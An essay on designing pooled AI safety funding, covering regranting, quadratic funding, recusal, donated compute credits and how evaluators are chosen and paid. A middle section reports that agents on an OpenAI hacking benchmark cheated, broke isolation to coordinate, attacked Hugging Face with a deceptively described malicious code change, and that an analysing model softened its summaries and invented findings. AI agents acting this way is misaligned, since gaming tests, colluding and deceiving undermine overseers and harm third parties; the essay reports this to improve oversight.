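An obvious risk of regranting is that regrantors will fund their friends. Some overlap between their contacts and their grantees is inevitable because regranting relies on local knowledge, but it becomes a concern if most of a regrantor's money goes to former colleagues or if several regrantors support the same small circle. Donors can also influence grants by choosing regrantors who share their views. A board without a donor majority should therefore choose the regrantors for fixed terms and include some from outside the usual organisations.

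The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a form of regranting to speed up its main process. According to SFF, individuals called "speculators" make early grants from personal budgets, which it adjusts in light of later results. They approved over $8 million in April and May 2026. Lightcone Commons has a similar system. If someone makes an urgent $10,000 grant, the first $10,000 that the next full round allocates to that project refills that person's budget. These adjustments give regrantors a reason to be careful, but also a reason to predict what the main assessors will like, which makes the early money less useful for dissenting work. A fund could let each regrantor spend perhaps a quarter of their budget without adjustment.

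Salaried staff can make small grants as well. EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds, made about 820 grants averaging about $43,000 through its Long-Term Future Fund. It is replacing that fund with one that has full-time staff and accepts applications all year. It argues that open applications bring in projects no funder would have thought to request. Staff can also follow a grantee for years, which is harder for someone who assesses proposals for a few months. But they belong to one organisation, so they may be more likely than independent regrantors to make the same mistakes as each other.

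### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding lets a large group of people decide through small donations, which the fund then tops up. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019) proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. If person *i* gives *cᵢ* dollars to a project, the project receives

$$F = \left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

Quadratic funding favors projects with many donors over those with one rich backer. It adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total to set how much the project gets. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, with nothing from the fund.

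The formula is designed to overcome free-riding on public goods, such as safety findings that anyone can use. Under this formula, an extra dollar from person *i* raises the project's total by the sum of everyone's square roots divided by √*cᵢ*. That person will keep giving until the increase is worth exactly a dollar to them. If *vᵢ* is the value to person *i* of one more dollar in the project, they stop when

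$$v_i = \frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}$$

Adding this up over all the donors gives exactly 1. The last dollar in the project is therefore worth a dollar to everyone combined, which is the condition for funding a public good at the right level.

The argument assumes that donors decide independently, know what the project is worth to them, and are who they say they are. It also leaves out the cost of raising the fund's share. Someone with $100 can open 100 accounts, give $1 from each and collect $10,000 for a favourite project. Identity checks make this harder, but they don't stop real people from coordinating. Suppose 5,000 employees of an AI company each give $10 to a project that their employer likes, and 500 unconnected people each give $10 to a rival project. The formula assigns $250 million to the first and $2.5 million to the second. Real funds have a fixed pot and scale these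 amounts down, but the first project would still get about $990,000 of a $1 million pot, and the company could secretly refund its employees for $50,000.

In quadratic funding, administrators can reduce the top-up when the same people keep supporting the same projects. This also penalises honest communities with shared interests, and organisers can evade it by varying who gives to what. In AI safety, a few companies have thousands of employees and most research groups have a few dozen, so quadratic funding is a poor way to make large grants. It might work for a small fund for public education or free software tools, where many people can judge the result and a cap on each project limits the damage from cheating. A burst of equal donations from new accounts would be a reason to stop the payment and investigate.

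### Matching the method to the grant

| Method | Donor influence | Openness to dissenting work | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Low if donors don't choose the reviewers | Poor, since one low score can sink a proposal | High for applicants and reviewers | Months |
| Panel with a lottery | Lower still for close decisions | Slightly better | About the same | Months |
| S-process | High if donors choose whom to follow | Good, since one assessor is enough | High for assessors, and a 5% fee at Lightcone Commons | Five months at SFF, about two planned at Lightcone Commons |
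| Regranting | Mostly through the choice of regrantors | Good if the regrantors think differently | Low | Days or weeks |
| Quadratic funding | High for anyone who can organise many people | Good for popular causes, poor for obscure ones | Low for experts, high for identity checks | Weeks |

A fund can combine these methods. For example, a $10 million fund could use a panel with a lottery to award $8.5 million to larger projects, and give ten regrantors $150,000 each for small or urgent ones. The S-process makes more sense when donors disagree so much that they wouldn't otherwise pool their money, because each donor can see that some of the money will go where an assessor they trust recommends.

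### Recusal in a small field

Every method that relies on experts will produce conflicts of interest in AI safety. Scott Alexander (2025) reported in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that his grants programme, which supported 42 of 654 applications, turned down some good ideas because of complicated conflicts. Rejecting proposals for this reason protects a fund's reputation but harms applicants who have done nothing wrong.

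A very broad recusal rule has similar drawbacks. Suppose a nine-person panel needs at least five members to judge a proposal. If the rule excludes each member from a given proposal 60% of the time, too few people will remain for about 73% of proposals. If it excludes each member 20% of the time, that happens for only about 2%. These figures assume that conflicts are independent, but they show why a fund can't exclude everyone who has met an applicant. Rules that are stricter for closer ties are better.

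| Link to the applicant | What the assessor may do |
|---|---|
| Works there, has money in it, is named in the proposal, or is related to or lives with a team member | Nothing, and the assessor can't see the proposal or its scores |
| Worked, published or studied with a team member in the past three years, or has a competing proposal in the round | Answer factual questions in writing, but not score |
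| Knows the team socially, or has publicly praised or attacked its approach | Disclose this and score |

Employees of an AI company should also stay out of decisions on proposals about that company or its competitors. Someone who works for the administrator and has no application in the round should settle doubtful cases. In an early SFF round, the assessors voted on one another's conflicts of interest, which requires people to judge colleagues whose goodwill they may need later in the same meeting.

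Recusal isn't always enough to deal with a conflict of interest, because the other assessors may still be reluctant to disappoint someone they work with. In the 2025 SFF round, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, was recommended for $1.607 million, most of it conditional on matching donations. Its president, Nate Soares, was an assessor on the main track, but $1.561 million of the recommendation came from the freedom track. The freedom assessors may simply have admired the institute's work, and nothing in the published figures suggests that Soares broke a rule. A fund can avoid having assessors judge a colleague's organisation by sending those applications to a few outside reviewers with a separate budget.

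An assessor can also help an applicant without scoring its proposal. Suppose Ana and Ben are assessors, and Ana isn't allowed to fund her own organisation. Ben likes both her organisation and a testing project. If Ana pays $200,000 for the testing project, Ben has $200,000 more to spend on her organisation. On an ordinary panel, she could get a similar result by giving low scores to her organisation's closest rivals. Panels can prevent this by excluding her from the review of rival proposals on the same topic. With the S-process, the administrator can run the program again, replacing Ana's opinions with the average of the other assessors' while still barring her share of the money from going to her own organisation. If her organisation gets less in the second run, the fund should pay the lower amount.

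## Accepting computing power and model access

AI companies can donate computing power and model access cheaply, so a pooled fund will probably get many such offers. These gifts usually give the donor more influence over the research than cash of the same value would, even when the donor doesn't specify a research topic.

### $100,000 in cash or in credits

Suppose a university team wants $100,000 to find out whether AI agents hide failed work. With cash, it would pay a researcher $55,000 and spend $15,000 on each of three companies' models. If one of those companies instead offers $100,000 in credits for its own models, the team can use $15,000 of them as planned, but it still can't pay for the researcher or the other two companies' models. The remaining $85,000 in credits will buy only more tests of the same company's models, so the team has a strong reason to redesign the study around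 those models.

Credits of this kind would make some studies difficult or impossible.

| Study | What stands in the way |
|---|---|
| Comparing one company's agents with its rivals' | The credits don't work on the rivals' models |
| Measuring how much AI helps novices in a laboratory | Most of the cost is people and equipment |
| Looking inside a model for signs of deception | The company may sell only the model's answers, not access to its workings |
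| Testing whether retraining removes a safeguard | The terms of use may forbid it |
| Checking whether a model behaves differently for known testers | The account shows the company who is testing |
| Repeating a test two years later | The credits may have expired, or the company may have retired the model |

Cash solves only some of these problems. A paying customer still has to accept the terms of use, and the company can often see the customer's prompts. But a team with cash can move to another provider, or rent machines and run an open-weight model privately. A team that depends on credits has to stay with the donor, which can withdraw them mid-experiment.

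Seeing the work early is useful to a donor because it could work out from a few weeks of prompts which weakness a team has found. The donor might then repair the weakness, which is good for everyone, or fix only the cases in the test so that the published result looks out of date.

Free credits may also favour established tests over new ones. The forum user ofirpress commented that developers usually give credits for a benchmark only once it is popular. Another participant said that the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses keys from the companies but also makes "mystery shopper" checks. Forum comments are weak evidence, but a fund could easily copy these checks by adding $5,000 in cash to every $100,000 in credits, so that researchers can repeat a few tests from an ordinary customer's account.

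The best argument for accepting credits is that companies will give more in credits than in cash. If running a model costs 30% of its list price, $100,000 in credits costs the company about $30,000, or less if the machines would otherwise sit idle. The company could instead give $30,000 in cash, so the credits are the better gift if they are worth more than that to the researchers. They easily are for a study of that company's models alone, but the team that wanted to compare three companies would be better off with the cash.

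### The credits on offer

The restrictions on a gift in kind depend a lot on what the donor sells. Amazon Web Services is giving the Alignment Project credits worth up to £5 million, which the company said in the UK government's announcement researchers can use to "run control experiments and stress test the safety of AI models". General cloud credits are fairly flexible, because a team can use rented machines for many models. Shared equally among the Project's 60 grants, the Amazon credits would come to up to about £83,000 each. But a mathematician working on the theory of alignment might have no use for them, and couldn't spend them on a research assistant.

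Thinking Machines, an American AI company, gives credits for a narrower service, its Tinker system for fine-tuning models (training them further on new examples). According to its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), people who study the safety of open-weight models can receive up to $50,000 in credits. The company deliberately left its list of topics open, but many of its suggestions involve fine-tuning, such as finding out whether safeguards survive it or whether training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere. These are good questions, and they are also the ones that researchers can answer with a fine-tuning service. One advantage of the programme is that other researchers can check results on open-weight models without the donor's permission.

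The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, offers cash, offices and private local computing through its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, with typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, according to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. It strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person and projects that use AI as their main tool. Local machines are a good way to keep prompts away from AI companies, but a researcher who can't travel to either city has little chance of using them.

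MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is unusually open about its gifts in kind. Its *Financial Transparency* lists $35,000 in credits from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 in credits from Google in 2025, and access to ChatGPT Pro and the coding tool Codex from OpenAI in 2026, worth an estimated $120,000. It also lists a 2025 gift from Thinking Machines but gives no value for it. Google's credits were worth about 0.5% of the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations listed for 2025, so MATS could easily do without them. The credits could have a larger effect on trainees' habits, since people who learn to do research with one company's tools may keep using them.

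Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 in cash for computing, so Epoch AI can buy from whichever company suits each study. A fund that can get cash on these terms should generally prefer it to donated computing. Epoch AI also promises to disclose its agreements with industry about both money and access to data.

### Free tokens at METR

METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Its cash accounts therefore understate how much it relies on the companies it examines. The measures of donor concentration described earlier also understate such reliance unless they include gifts in kind.

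A theft in March 2026 gave some idea of how large these gifts can be. A METR researcher had put an app for managing AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and a fault in the app silently turned off its login. An attacker found the machine and asked an agent to reveal its API key, the code that lets software use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that a model developer had given METR. According to METR (2026), the attacker didn't reach any sensitive information.

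METR was slow to notice partly because it often uses huge numbers of tokens. It also wasn't paying for them, so cost didn't limit usage, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on that kind of key. A paying customer would probably have noticed a bill of roughly $200,000 a week. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. A fund should require both alerts and a spending limit for any free account.

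### Investigating OpenAI with OpenAI's credits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

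After OpenAI reported the attack, METR called for AI companies to keep records of such incidents and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examine the attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after it invited them back twice to look at more data. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

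OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so the team had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits.

The money was probably the least important part of this gift, since it was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had just raised. OpenAI's permission to use the models so heavily would have been much harder to replace. The company first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. If the average transcript had five million tokens, reading all 1,300 transcripts once would take nearly three hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Reading them 20 times, looking for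 something different each time, would take 54 hours at the first limit, which is longer than the visit was originally planned to last.

OpenAI also had to remove the filters that stop its models from helping with hacking, because they obstructed the investigation. A company's ordinary safeguards are likely to be a bigger problem for a university team with a standard account than for investigators the company has invited into its offices.

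### The same model as analyst and participant

The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The other 95% used an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't question because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often sided with the agents it was reading about. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The Sol agent that summarised this didn't clearly explain that the proposal was deceptive. When the team asked another AI agent to review the episode, it suggested that the summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the other attacking agents had approved it. Analysis agents also missed a lot of data for one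 chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but could not rule it out.

The team was open about these problems. It warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo's *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026). TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) noted that one company was the subject of the inquiry, supplied the tool and paid for it. It also quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who called the tools "unproven and currently flawed" and the human time "completely inadequate".

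A different company's model might have made different mistakes. Readers of the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked whether the team had been allowed to use one, but the discussion didn't settle the question. OpenAI would have had good reason not to send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor, but it could have let the team run an open-weight model on OpenAI's machines. Running it on a tenth of the transcripts, about 130, would have been enough to check whether another model judged the agents more harshly.

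Paying cash for the tokens would not have changed the other limits on the investigation. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms.

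OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this power to hide the main findings. The report describes a large, coordinated attack by the company's own agents, and the investigators wrote that, apart from the removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The return visits also improved the evidence, because the investigators had only about 285 transcripts until the third one. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside assessment informed the company's own analysis, so OpenAI benefited from giving more access.

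But the investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. METR similarly acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of the process. One forum commenter argued that the team's free tokens and access to future incidents depended entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. METR could pay OpenAI or another provider for tokens, but only OpenAI could supply the transcripts of its next incident.

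### Terms for accepting a gift in kind

A fund can remove much of this influence by negotiating the terms before it accepts a gift. Every term costs the provider something.

| Term | What the provider agrees to | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fair price | The fund counts credits at the price large customers pay, and only when researchers use them | A bigger headline figure, and any votes or seats that come with it |
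| Neutral allocator | An organisation that sells no AI decides who gets the credits | The choice of which teams to help |
| Choice of provider | Researchers pick among several providers and can switch | Guaranteed users for its products |
| No topic conditions | Researchers can study anything within the fund's purpose | The ability to avoid paying for embarrassing results |
| No inspection | Its staff don't read prompts or unpublished results | Early knowledge of findings, and some ability to spot misuse |
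| Access to the end | The credits and the model last as long as the project | Machines and staff time for old models |
| Good-faith testing | It doesn't suspend or sue researchers who follow agreed rules | A quick way to close suspicious accounts |
| Disclosure | The fund publishes the gift, its terms and any refusals | Privacy about what it refused |

The price used to value credits matters most when a donor's power over the fund depends on how much it gives. Suppose a company pledges $5 million in credits at list price, but large customers pay 40% less, so the pledge is worth $3 million. If researchers use only 60% of the credits before they expire, the company has given $1.8 million. If the pledge were counted at $5 million, the company would outrank a foundation that gave $4 million in cash.

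Letting researchers choose their provider is harder, because they won't want credits in the same proportions as companies give them. Suppose four companies pledge $1 million each in credits, and researchers want $1.6 million from company A, $1.2 million from B, $800,000 from C and $400,000 from D. Demand for A and B exceeds their pledges by $800,000 in total, leaving the same amount unused at C and D. The fund could ask C and D to replace their unused credits with the cash it would have cost them to provide those credits. If that cost is 30% of the price, the fund gets $240,000 to spend on services from A and B. C and D spend no more than they promised, though they may dislike paying for a competitor's services, which they can avoid by offering something researchers want.

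Of all the terms, companies can most reasonably resist a ban on inspecting prompts. They monitor accounts partly to catch people who want help with weapons or hacking, and a stolen research account would be very useful to a criminal. In May 2026, hackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models, and METR had to shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated. METR treats keys to models that lack safeguards as much more sensitive than ordinary keys.

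A workable compromise would let automated systems look for misuse but require the allocator's consent before any of the provider's employees read a researcher's prompts. The allocator could also give the provider account numbers instead of names, so that it can't easily tell who is testing what. For ordinary public models, the provider can go further and not record prompts at all. METR's security rules already allow for public models used this way. The fund should pay for recipients' security in any grant that includes unusually powerful access, because a small research group is unlikely to have a security team.

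Guaranteed access is expensive if it means keeping every old model running for three years. A company could instead make an old model available for one week every three months, which would be enough for most repeat tests. The company would still need the ability to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. OpenAI had an understandable reason to lock away a model whose agents had attacked another company, but doing so also prevented outsiders from testing what else the model would have done. In such cases, the agreement could require the company to preserve the model and let independent experts decide whether researchers can study it in a sealed facility.

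For unreleased models, a fund can ask each company to list the ones it will share, answer every request within 14 days and explain any refusal. The fund can then publish the number of refusals. A company could still refuse, but outsiders would notice if the company in the imaginary $10 million fund blocked a study of its newest agent.

### The US National AI Research Resource

The United States already has a large programme in which companies donate resources and another organisation manages access to them. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation (NSF) in January 2024. It gives researchers and students computing power, data, models and training from government and private providers. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects with the participation of more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's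 *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

NSF is setting up a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Both belong to public universities. The centre will coordinate the providers, run a single portal for researchers and collect their feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. An AI safety fund needs a similar service.

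NAIRR is good evidence that companies will contribute to a shared pool run by a public body. It is weaker evidence that they would do so for research into their own failures, because NAIRR supports science in general, and a biologist using donated computing to study proteins doesn't threaten the donor. The number of projects doesn't show whether companies would support such research either. It would be more useful to know how many researchers got the provider they asked for, how often a partner refused a project, and whether any project produced a result that embarrassed a partner.

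A public pool is also unlikely to keep up with the largest AI companies. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out of" the very highest end of computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. The agency instead aims to give many researchers access to the next level down, close enough to the top that a promising idea can move up. This should be enough for much of the research on open-weight models that Thinking Machines wants to support, but not for studying a danger that appears only in the largest models. An AI safety fund would therefore still need agreements with the companies that have those models.

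NSF's newest programme depends even more on what partners contribute. It will spend $100 million on up to ten regional computing hubs. NSF says it will pay for coordination, training and teaching, while universities, states, companies and philanthropists pool resources to build and run the computers. Public money supports more computing this way, but a hub could lose much of its computing power if a big partner left. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, though a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one.

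A $10 million safety fund is too small to build anything like this, but it could pay a university computing centre to hold its credits and allocate them to the teams reviewers have chosen, under the terms above. It should also keep perhaps a fifth of its computing budget in cash for studies that no donor's credits will cover.

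## Choosing and paying evaluators

Evaluators need computing power and model access just as researchers do, but they judge a particular company, and that company has a strong interest in who the evaluator is. A fund that supports evaluation has to settle who selects the evaluator, who pays, and who decides what the evaluator can see. A different party can fill each of these roles, although people often treat them as a single question about independence.

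Selection can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest, no matter who pays them. Suppose five evaluators use different methods, which would find a certain fault in a model 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. An evaluator chosen at random would miss the fault 30% of the time on average, but a company that knows the evaluators' records can pick the one that misses it 50% of the time.

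Payment adds a separate pressure, because an evaluator that wants the next contract has a reason to soften its report. The evaluator's access limits what it can find out. The company controls that access in all five arrangements below, unless a law or contract takes that power away.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee selects and pays | The company | The company | Evaluators compete to please their clients |
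| Auditee pays but doesn't select | A regulator, a fund or a lottery | The company, at a fixed fee | Someone has to set the fee and keep a list of qualified evaluators |
| Pool selects and pays | The administrator | Several companies, perhaps with other donors | The companies may control the administrator |
| State selects and pays | A public agency | Taxpayers or a levy | Ministers may want a particular result |
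| Philanthropy pays | The evaluator and the company, by negotiation | Foundations and individuals | The evaluator has no right to examine anyone |

Ordinary financial auditing uses the first arrangement. Koivula and Tlaie cite its best-known failure, at Enron. The company's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. The PCAOB now inspects American audit firms, but public companies still hire their own auditors.

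### 473 factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court created a system of environmental audits in 1996. Each year, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private firm to audit them. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

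The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. Yet factories and auditors told researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or roughly $200. For most factories, even the average price of about 24,000 rupees was less than the cost of taking and analysing the readings properly, so some auditors were presumably making readings up.

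Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and chose about half at random for a two-year treatment with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
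- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, set in advance, that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency rechecked a random sample of each auditor's readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a recheck was 20%, but not when one would happen. The agency measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the rechecks showed them to be.

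The other factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same technical agencies made unannounced visits to a random sample of these factories too, so the researchers could check the auditors' reports against actual conditions. In this control group, 29% of audits falsely reported readings below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

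The treatment made auditors 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit, cutting such reports from about 29 in 100 to about six. Some audit firms worked for both groups of factories at the same time and reported more truthfully for the treated ones. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and didn't depend on finding more honest people.

The factories then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a unit based on how much readings normally vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

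Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only as a package, so nobody can say how much of the 80% came from the central pool. They had some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that paying for accuracy helped on its own. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the research, the study led the regulator to reform its system in January 2015. 3ie's summary of the new rules mentions random assignment and rechecks but not central payment, so an AI fund that adopted only central payment might be adopting a part the regulator left out.

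### From 473 factories to six AI companies

Duflo and colleagues warned that their results may not apply to other industries. The basic incentive probably carries over, because an evaluator has less reason to flatter a client that can't dismiss it. But Gujarat's audit market was corrupt, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. They are more likely to ask narrow questions or word their findings gently, and rechecking the numbers wouldn't catch either problem.

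The rechecks would also need a different design, because an AI evaluator might examine far fewer companies than a factory audit team examined factories. If each factory had a 20% chance of a recheck, a team auditing 15 factories had about a 96% chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that examined two companies a year would have only a 36% chance. A fund should therefore recheck part of every evaluation, rather than fully recheck a random fifth of them.

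Checking an evaluator's work is fairly easy when a test has a definite answer, such as whether a model can complete a hacking task. But two competent teams could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive its users. In such cases, the second team should work without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the fund should publish both teams' conclusions. It shouldn't pay bonuses for agreement, because that would give evaluators a reason to predict what the other team will say. Rewarding auditors for accuracy was safer in Gujarat because the technical agency was measuring something physical.

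Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators and each has a specialty. A fund could keep a list of qualified groups for each subject, such as hacking or deception, and draw at random from the relevant list. The company being evaluated could object to a group over a conflict of interest, but an independent person would decide whether the objection was valid. If only one group on a list is competent, the draw is pointless, and the fund would do better to spend money on training a second.

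The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a factory in response to a report, while an accurate report on an AI company may lead to nothing except bad publicity. A fund that copied the whole package could therefore get truthful reports without getting safer models.

### Three policies on company money

Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from the companies they examine. METR has never done so, and says it also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or at their direction. Donations fund most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR says that independent money lets it follow the most promising research directions and helps keep its findings accurate. Refusing employees' donations is sensible, since many of them own shares that could lose value after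 a harsh report. But under METR's policy, philanthropists pay for inspections of some of the richest companies in the world.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, generally charges the companies it evaluates a fair market price. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo wants evaluation to develop like larger, well-established industries, where people get fair pay for their work. Apollo considers this policy suitable until other mechanisms are ready. Its fee can never depend on what it finds, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone at Apollo with a financial interest in a company does not take part in evaluating it.

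These rules guard well against crude bribes, but they can't fully remove the pressure to win renewal, because a fee that doesn't depend on what Apollo finds this year doesn't guarantee a contract next year. Apollo could reduce that pressure by publishing the share of its income that comes from each company.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) takes a middle position, refusing cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepting credits for using models from six companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its director, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, he argues that an explicit policy is better than drifting towards auditees' money and weak standards, and he cites financial auditing as a warning. For larger-scale evaluation, he has suggested pooled industry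 funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI's policy still leaves it dependent on companies for computing. However, a group that runs short of credits can buy more, while one that loses its largest client may have to dismiss staff.

A pooled fund can largely avoid this dispute by paying evaluators what Apollo considers a fair price, using money that no single auditee controls. That also protects smaller evaluators, which can't easily raise tens of millions of dollars as METR has.

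### A pool that selects the evaluator

Koivula and Tlaie called their version the AI Assessment Fund. They compared it with TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Industries can therefore pay for shared inspection without waiting for a law, at least when the danger is obvious and might also harm the owners.

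Besides the 0.05% contribution, their plan called for an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool money. Evaluators would need a record of similar work and good internal security to qualify. The fund would approve evaluation methods and update them as the technology changed. It would also give evaluators a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliated.

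The plan's weak point is its choice of founder. Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund, and cited the Meridian Institute's independent management as a precedent. The Forum now runs that fund itself, so a pool set up the same way would let a board of company employees choose who inspects their employers. The pool would need a separate board, without a company majority, before it assigned its first evaluator.

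They also proposed rotating evaluators after a set period, so that no group grows too close to a company. If a team needs three months to learn a company's technical systems, a team replaced every year spends a quarter of its time learning them, while one replaced every three years spends about 8%. Three years, which was also the limit in Gujarat, seems a reasonable compromise. But Gujarat's experience shows that rotation alone does little if the company picks the replacement.

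*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats payment arrangements as one of several safeguards. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators that its proposals would help to fund. The paper recommends compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. An appendix covers the risks of "auditee pays" models and the alternatives, which the paper recommends exploring urgently.

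The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, which could help a fund specify what it is buying. Without such labels, a two-day visit and a four-month investigation can both appear in a press release as an "independent assessment". Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

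Two of the paper's other recommendations resemble Gujarat's rechecks. The first is for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good the audits are. The second is to create a body modelled on the PCAOB that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

None of this would be expensive for the companies. An evaluation by a team of six over four months takes two person-years. If each person-year costs $600,000, including computing, the evaluation costs $1.2 million. One evaluation at each of six companies would cost $7.2 million a year, and rechecks at half the cost would bring the total to $10.8 million. That is nearly as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised in total, but it would pay for only 18 full-time evaluators. Finding 18 qualified people who hold no shares in AI companies may be harder than finding the money.

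### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, the company published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

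On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators whose staff would work inside the company. They included Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Evaluator | Subject | Team or duration | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
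| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Not announced | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of models during training | Not announced | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

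Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the project, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

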